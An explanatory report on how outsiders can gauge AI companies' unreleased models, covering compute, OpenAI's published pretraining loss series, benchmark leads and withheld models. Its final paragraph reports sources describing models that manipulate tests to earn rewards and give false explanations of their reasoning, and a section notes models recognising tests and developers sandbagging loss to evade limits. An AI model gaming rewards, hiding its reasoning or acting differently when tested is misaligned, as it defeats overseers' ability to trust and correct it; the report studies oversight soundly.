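Compute is a much better guide to who could have trained a model of a given size. A 90-day training run using the informal figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 418,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, running at 40% of peak speed. The table compares that number with Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity five developers were using in December 2025.

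| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share needed for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 35% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 42% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 68% |

All five companies had enough chips by total count, though SpaceXAI would have had to give up most of its other work. The comparison overstates their capacity for a single run, because each company's chips are spread over many sites and a run needs fast connections between them.

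The same calculation can rule a company out. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year. That would buy about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the lowest price and highest efficiency that Denain and Wu consider, and with faster, less precise arithmetic. MiniMax therefore could not have secretly trained a model of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that period, even if it had spent nothing on experiments, and neither could any university. The shortfall is a factor of seven, so outsiders can be confident of this despite all the errors in the inputs.

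Such an exclusion doesn't show how MiniMax's models compare with larger ones, since a company can copy methods or buy data that a richer rival paid to develop. The same reasoning excludes hardly anything for the leading companies. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each probably had more than a million by the end of 2025, so any of them could have trained and withheld a model on GPT-4's scale without a visible change in its buildings or accounts.

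## Pretraining loss as a published measure

In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well each of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 predicts text. Unlike training compute, which measures the resources used to train a model, these figures measure the result. They include an unreleased model, so they show the gap between it and OpenAI's released models on a single scale, though only for the pretraining stage.

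### From probabilities to one number

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its log-perplexity, testers run it on text that its developer kept out of the training data, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

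Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The log-perplexity is their average, 0.77. A model that gave every correct token 100% would score 0.

Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 21*). With natural logarithms, that is e^L, or 2.15 in the example. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction gives 1.

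OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which standard training software computes with natural logarithms. If OpenAI did the same, a log-perplexity of 0.91 is a perplexity of 2.48, and 0.76 is 2.14. If it used base 2, the perplexities would be 1.88 and 1.69. The base doesn't affect how the models rank, but two companies have to use the same base to compare their figures.

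### OpenAI's series

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on the loss on this code to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. The table shows the values from his essay, with perplexities calculated using natural logarithms. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct tokens.

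| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Range still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

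The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a 100-token passage, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

The essay's chart has more models. thezvi reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The scores improve from GPT-5.3 onward, with a very large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

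That last gap is the one between released and unreleased models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported, and published the chart five days later. The gap between a company's public and private models should be smallest just after a release, yet OpenAI already had a better pretrained model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had described Astra as the company's new frontier model, which was true of its products but not of its pretrained models.

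GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was near GPT-4's 0.91, and about half a year later the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model was near 0.82, a fall of roughly 0.015 a month. At this pace, an internal model with a loss 0.03 lower than the public one would be two months ahead. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the same difference would have meant a lead of years, because the loss hardly moved.

Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. He says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

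### Why companies' scores don't compare

Microsoft soon reported that its own model, MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) gives the same figure. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, placed the score in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He called the scores directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and the two models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. He also called this access a special case.

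Companies usually use different tokenizers, and log-perplexity is an average per token. One tokenizer might treat "perplexity" as a single token, while another splits it into "perplex" and "ity". The second piece is almost certain given the first, so it lowers the average loss even though the model is no better at predicting the text.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adjusted models' perplexity scores for their tokenizers, which changed the scores by anywhere from zero to over 20%. A curve it fitted to 13 models implies that doubling a model's parameters lowers its adjusted perplexity by about 19%. Changing a model's tokenizer can therefore affect its raw score as much as doubling its parameters.

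Suleyman suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead. A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, so the same file has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a company uses. The conversion is:

bits per byte = L × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens gives the total loss for the file. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the total from natural logarithms to base 2, and dividing by the number of bytes gives an average that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer split the text. The invented example below uses a file of one million bytes.

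| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 312,500 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total loss, natural logarithms | 200,000 | 218,750 |
| Total loss in bits | 288,539 | 315,590 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.316 |

Company B's model predicts the file about 9% worse than company A's, even though its log-perplexity is lower. If it had predicted the file as well as company A's model, its log-perplexity would have been 0.64.

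Software for this kind of comparison already exists. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis*, the guide to an open-source tool, describes scoring every byte of a raw text. Users can also specify the exact version of a dataset, so that two people don't unknowingly test different files.

Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of text. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures how well models fit many kinds of text, because a good fit to one kind may not carry over to others. A company whose models are best at code could lead on OpenAI's test and trail on legal documents or conversation.

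The training data also matter. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models' benchmark scores closely follow the overlap in words between the benchmark and their training data. It measured the overlap by whole words, so tokenizers cannot explain the result. Log-perplexity probably has the same weakness, since it directly rewards familiarity with a text's vocabulary. If OpenAI trained its models on other parts of its codebase, they would have learned names and coding habits that also appear in the test snapshot. Microsoft's model would then seem less capable than it is, even with the same file and tokenizer.

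### Does a lower loss mean a more intelligent model?

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods, such as reinforcement learning, draw them out. On this view, log-perplexity measures how much there is to draw out. He also expects log-perplexity to remain informative as tests change, whereas GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are the hardest pair to explain under this argument. Their losses are close, but on Ho and colleagues' scale even GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2, was nearly two years of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4. An outsider with only OpenAI's loss figures would have seen almost no progress from early 2023 to late 2025. thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score alike, though GPT-4.5 reportedly disappointed OpenAI and GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI.

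Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason in writing greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its log-perplexity. He answers that GPT-4's loss was already low enough for it to reason productively, and that this motivated the later training. That would explain how the ability arose, but a weak product and a strong one can still have the same loss. If a company's private lead came entirely from better post-training, its loss figures would not show it.

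Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Code and prose can continue in more than one sensible way, so no model can predict them perfectly, and some loss is unavoidable. The table shows how much avoidable loss would be left under two assumed values for this minimum.

| Assumed floor | Left at 0.91 | Left at 0.76 | Left at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
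| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.30, but 44% if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. That may be right, but it makes loss hard to use for measuring a gap, since a lead of 0.03 could be minor or very large depending on how close the floor is.

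An average over tokens can also hide the few that matter most. One wrong comparison sign may break a 200-token program, but halving the probability a model gives to the right sign raises the average loss by just 0.003. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. This appears to be a general finding rather than a reply to Pachocki.

The series also does not establish that a lower loss caused the new abilities. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results after the company moved to the model with a loss of 0.76, but thezvi points out that most things about AI models improve over time, so the two would have coincided anyway. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 based on recent progress, but does not know what they will be.

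### A possible artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI and compute, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

A change of tokenizer is one way it could happen. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched for GPT-4o to o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary generally splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. Suppose the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the test code. A model that scored 0.91 with it would have scored about 0.86 with the old one, so an uncorrected chart would hide an improvement equal to about a third of the distance between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

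This would make the flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 partly an illusion. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. A small test text is more likely to distort the level of the scores than the shape of the curve, because every model is tested on the same text.

A pause in the growth of pretraining compute could also explain the flat stretch. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, OpenAI might not have scaled up further because it was short of chips and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run large enough to continue the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch's researchers expected growth in pretraining to resume with GPT-6. This history would produce roughly the long plateau and later fall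 seen in the curve without any measurement error, although an error could still have exaggerated the pattern.

### Responses up to early December

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure, calling perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was exactly the right measure for pacing development but thought it much better than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute would miss these gains, but those made in pretraining would show up as a lower loss.

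Microsoft went furthest among the other developers. Besides the score for MAI-2 Base, Suleyman committed the company to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. He did not endorse a particular limit in that statement.

thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if nobody could yet compare them across companies, since the path of one company's models would be informative by itself. Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but, according to thezvi, had not named a concrete alternative. It may also have had a legal reason to wait, because it had just listed its shares and was in a period of restricted communication until 14 December. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's redacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, though he has no inside information.

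Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, returned to the subject in a statement on 30 November. They called perplexity the closest thing to a "model IQ" and promised to publish OpenAI's results regularly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Regular updates would keep the series useful for measuring the gap after the next training run.

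### Limits tied to the measure

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour. Once developers had met that condition, they would set the next limit. He also wants them to have shared rules, by the time anyone first uses these models, for testing the models and challenging the arguments that they are safe.

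The reason for stopping at a given loss is that current safety checks may not work beyond it. Pachocki expects that between 0.68 and 0.70, the main methods of checking a model's aims will degrade further and models will more often recognise that they are being tested. PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention, in either the essay or TechCrunch's report on it, of another developer agreeing to the limits.

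Altman and Brockman described a similar system of tiers, in which a company must show that it has protected itself against the risks of the next tier before it moves up. UA.News notes that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In his essay published the same day, Amodei preferred a law against training or using models that reach a set level of capability without proper safeguards. A government agency would choose the thresholds.

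Developers track loss throughout pretraining, so a company could stop a run before it crossed a limit on loss. A limit on tested capability lacks this practical advantage because most abilities become clear only after further training. However, a company could stay within the loss limit and keep improving its models through post-training. OpenAI's models became far more capable this way between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover such gains.

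A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of the incentive on a leaderboard. A developer could, for instance, leave some code out of the training data, which would raise the loss on OpenAI's test while the model improved at everything else. Regulators would need several kinds of test text to catch this, and would have to keep some of them secret.

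### Checking a reported value

Scoring a text takes very little compute. A model with a trillion active parameters performs about two trillion operations per token, so 250,000 tokens would take 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the computing power of one H100 could do that in about 20 minutes.

Access is much harder to get. Pachocki's figures describe base models, but customers use post-trained models, which assign different probabilities to tokens. Customers also normally receive a model's answers, not its probability for each token in a text they supply. To reproduce a reported value, an outsider would need the base model or supervised use of it, the exact test file, the tokenizer and the base of the logarithm.

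The outsider would also have to rule out contamination, either by searching the training data for copies of the test file or by using text written after training ended. To keep the file out of later training data, an evaluator could hold it privately and publish only its digital fingerprint, so that others could later check that the file hadn't been changed.

Even a correct score could mislead if the company submitted an old or deliberately weakened model, so an evaluator would need to see the list of training runs as well as the models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who could see both because they would have ongoing access like an employee's and could inspect training processes as well as finished models. Microsoft's result can't replace this access, because Microsoft scored only its own model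 and so confirmed none of the values that OpenAI reported for its own.

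## What companies reveal about unreleased models

OpenAI's loss figures cover one stage of training at one company. Outsiders also learn about unreleased models when a company publishes test scores for one, announces a mathematical proof one produced, or accidentally leaks its own documents. This evidence about the gap between released and unreleased models can show what a particular unreleased model does, but the company usually decides which results outsiders see and when.

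### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Outsiders heard of the model through a leak in late March 2026, saw its test scores less than two weeks later, and could use a comparable model two months after that.

A faulty setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two of them, drafts of the same announcement that named the model Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. According to the drafts, the model was larger and more intelligent than Anthropic's Opus models and had "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Because the drafts were marketing copy, they were better evidence that the model existed than of how capable it was. The model's stage of development was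 also unclear. According to one draft, Anthropic had finished training it, but a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was developing it.

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card with Mythos Preview's scores. R&D World (2026) listed them beside those of released models and found that Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The table shows scores on eight of the benchmarks, in percent. The last two columns give Mythos Preview's lead in percentage points.

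| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best reported score of a released model | Lead over Opus 4.6 | Lead over best released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 93.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 (Opus 4.6) | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) | 16.6 | 6.9 |
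| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) | 55.3 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 (GPT-5.4) | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| GraphWalks (very long inputs) | 80.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 (Opus 4.6) | 41.3 | 41.3 |

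The size of the lead depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. On USAMO, the US mathematical olympiad, Mythos Preview was 55 points ahead of Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, but only 2.4 ahead of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. In points, GPT-5.4 had covered 96% of the distance between the two Anthropic models. Small differences count for more near the top of a scale, but even on the logistic curve that the ECI uses, the share is 82%. The best public models were much further behind on software and long inputs.

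Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect something other than greater capability. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it passed about 470 tasks, including at least roughly 50 with faulty tests. Its solutions may have been correct and happened to satisfy those tests, or it may have seen the tests in training. Opus 4.6 could have achieved its score on sound tasks alone.

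A longer time limit on Terminal-Bench also widened Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 from about 7 points to about 17. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82.0% to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4's reported score stayed almost the same, at 75.3%.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic reported no false-positive rate for its hacking tests, R&D World noted. A model that finds 50 real flaws is much less useful if it also reports 5,000 false ones. Khlaaf also pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the model with conventional programs that search code for flaws, so its scores show an advance over earlier Claude models but not over the tools security teams already had.

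Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, so it has no release date. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos Preview system card. Fable 5's ECI score is 3.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's, the record from March. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was a little over three months ahead of the public frontier, based on progress of 14 points a year. The estimate is rough because the two scores' 90% intervals overlap and Anthropic may have improved the model before June.

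OpenAI closed most of that gap later in April when it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 0.8 points below Fable 5. So the public frontier was well behind on general ability for about three weeks at most, and only slightly behind for the rest of the 63 days.

It is harder to tell when public models gained hacking ability, which was Anthropic's stated reason for restricting access. An open-weight model that could build complete exploits was available by 21 August, 136 days after the system card. Closed models on sale may have had the ability sooner, but with filters that kept customers from using it.

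Safety was probably not the only reason for the restricted release. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before a general release. R&D World argues that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Anthropic's chat service had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% availability), and days earlier the company had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software. Release delays can therefore reflect limited computing capacity as well as caution.

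### How long models wait

Companies rarely publish both the date they finished training a model and the date they first used it, and their remarks about timing can be imprecise. In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He did not specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. The delay between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one.

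Some delayed models are never released, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed it had held the model back to allow more time for safety work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public on 17 November.

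OpenAI has published mathematical work by another model that it has kept private. The work began on 1 September, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Yeni Şafak still described the model as unreleased on 24 November, citing Axios.

| Model | Earliest dated stage | Public release | Delay | When outsiders knew |
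|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 (Cloutier and colleagues) | March 2023 (Cloutier and colleagues) | 218 days | Only afterwards |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 (AI Frontiers) | Still withheld at GPT-5's launch in August 2025 (AI Frontiers) | Weeks at least; AI Frontiers expected months | While OpenAI withheld it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | End of training, mid-February 2026 (assumed by Cloutier and colleagues) | Fable 5 as substitute, 9 June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 114 days | Existence from the March leak; training date only afterwards |
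| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report of the decision, 28 September 2026 (Wall Street Journal) | None; successor on 17 November (Exame) | 50 days to the successor | While OpenAI withheld it |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Start of the mathematics project, 1 September 2026 (Hindustan Times) | None by 24 November (Yeni Şafak) | At least 84 days | While OpenAI withheld it |

The delays start at different stages. Those for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview start at the end of training. Those for the olympiad model, GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model start at an announcement, a press report or a known use, so they understate how long OpenAI had each model. An average of the completed delays would also be too short, because it would leave out models still awaiting release and models that the company abandoned.

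Mythos Preview's delay was about half as long as GPT-4's, but the capability gap may have been almost as large because the public frontier was rising faster. In GPT-4's time the frontier was rising by about 8 ECI points a year, so a 218-day delay corresponded to 4.8 points. For Mythos Preview, the rate was 14 points a year, so a 114-day delay corresponded to 4.4 points.

A delay's effect on the gap also depends on whether training continues. Infobae reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During those 11 days, the public could not get a better OpenAI model, but the company's best private models had largely stopped improving too. If OpenAI had delayed only the release, its private lead would have kept growing.

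### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A company can also show what an unreleased model can do by publishing the model's work. Mathematics suits this well because others can check a proof without using the model that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results.

The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the attempts. The success rate may be different, because the other attempts could include correct but minor results as well as failures. Still, knowing the number of attempts makes this much more informative than an announcement of a single success,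 which could be the only one in thousands of tries.

The manuscripts can't show how far the model is ahead of released ones, because that would require giving the released models the same problems and computing budget. Testing a released model on only the 372 published families would be unfair to it, because OpenAI chose problems its own model had solved. A fair test would use all 4,000, including any that only the released model might solve. Outsiders also can't reproduce the original conditions, because OpenAI didn't publish its prompts or the model's name. The published proofs may also contaminate the training data of later models.

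OpenAI reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which suggests that most of the results came from the model's ability and not just from a huge amount of computing. But the most famous results were often exceptions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two that did not follow the standard procedure. One is about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, and people edited that manuscript to make it readable. The other is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry.

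OpenAI spent far more on its September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. A company that can spend that much on one problem could outperform its customers even if both had the same model.

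Checking began to find errors within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*. It withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, so at least that share had problems. Many of the proofs, but not all, have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, and the panel did not endorse the results.

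### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, first stated in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper.

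The evidence that the proof is correct is very strong. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the result on 21 November after their communities had checked it with several independent programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. A public log of the checks, kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, recorded that someone had rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, ENTER.CO reported. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

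Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in a file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that reviewers used two independent tools to compare the statement with the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and that the two matched. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general one.

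Mathematicians still don't understand the proof. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people can read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The lack of an explanation matters less for measuring capability, because a correct proof is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together.

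It is much harder to say what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge chose the approach and adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier field, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he is not an expert in the parts it worked out.

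The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and the model to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge had trained in number theory and spent about six weeks on the project. A less expert user of the same model might have made no progress. Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or computing budget.

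An earlier attempt gives a partial comparison. In August 2026, Anthropic published a result about prime numbers from what Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* calls an unreleased research version of Claude. According to Anthropic, someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but produced the new result as a by-product. Three months later, an internal Claude and Alpöge succeeded. A better model could explain the difference, but so could Alpöge's choice of approach or a larger computing budget, so comparing the two attempts cannot show how much the model improved.

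Measuring the gap would require giving equally skilled mathematicians similar problems and the same computing budget, with some using the best released model and others the unreleased one. Neither company has described such an experiment, so the demonstrations give a lower limit on what an unreleased model can do with expert help, but no lower limit on its lead over a released model with the same help.

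### Companies' measurements of themselves

Companies can measure their unreleased models much more often than they produce famous proofs, and they have begun to publish some of the results, which vary in quality. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

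METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed, the wording, and answer options that were too coarse to show intermediate levels of help. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If all 20 randomly chosen employees in a hypothetical survey say that a model can't replace a researcher, up to 14% of all employees could still believe that it can, at 95% confidence. If 200 employees all gave that answer, the limit would fall to about 1.5%. But a larger survey would not fix poor judgement, since all 200 could be wrong about how much a model helps them.

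METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. The lack of reports was evidence only because customers had been using Opus 4.6, so it would not be evidence of low risk for an unreleased model.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review that took account of the expected changes. Its original criticisms remained available, so readers could see what Anthropic had argued before the revision. METR also recommended adding other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

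By September Anthropic was publishing a numerical measure, its R&D Automation Index. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings were accurate, the index measures how the company divides work between its staff and Claude, which can change without a better model. Staff might trust an existing model with larger projects, or the company might take on more work that Claude does well. The rise is evidence of much greater internal use, but it can't be used to calculate a lead over released models.

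OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI itself judged that the system met this definition. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks measures the model and its supervisors together, as the Riemann proof does.

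Company reports can also understate progress, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered the unreleased Model 2. Readers therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that companies always exaggerate.

### Unnamed sources and commercial motives

On 24 November Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their unreleased models are too powerful to release safely. Business Today summarises the employees' claim as saying that these models are "far more capable" than public ones, while Exame limits the advantage to mathematics, science and AI research. Exame's narrower claim fits the public demonstrations better, since these show little about other kinds of work.

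Anthropic confirmed to Axios that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, and OpenAI confirmed that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company quantified how far its unreleased models were ahead of its public ones or announced a general halt to releases.

The two dozen sources may not be independent, because people at one company may have seen the same test result or heard the same claim from a colleague. Readers also cannot tell how many of them had used the models. Some want training to stop, which gives them a reason to emphasise how powerful the models are, while others think the problems can be fixed. Agreement among so many people is good evidence that unreleased models seem substantially better to insiders, but it doesn't show whether the models are three months or a year ahead.

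The Axios report also gives a reason to be cautious about the companies' own test scores. Its sources described models that manipulate their tests to earn rewards during training and give false explanations of their reasoning. The manipulation could make an unreleased model look more capable than it is, and the false explanations could keep the company from finding the error before it publishes the score.

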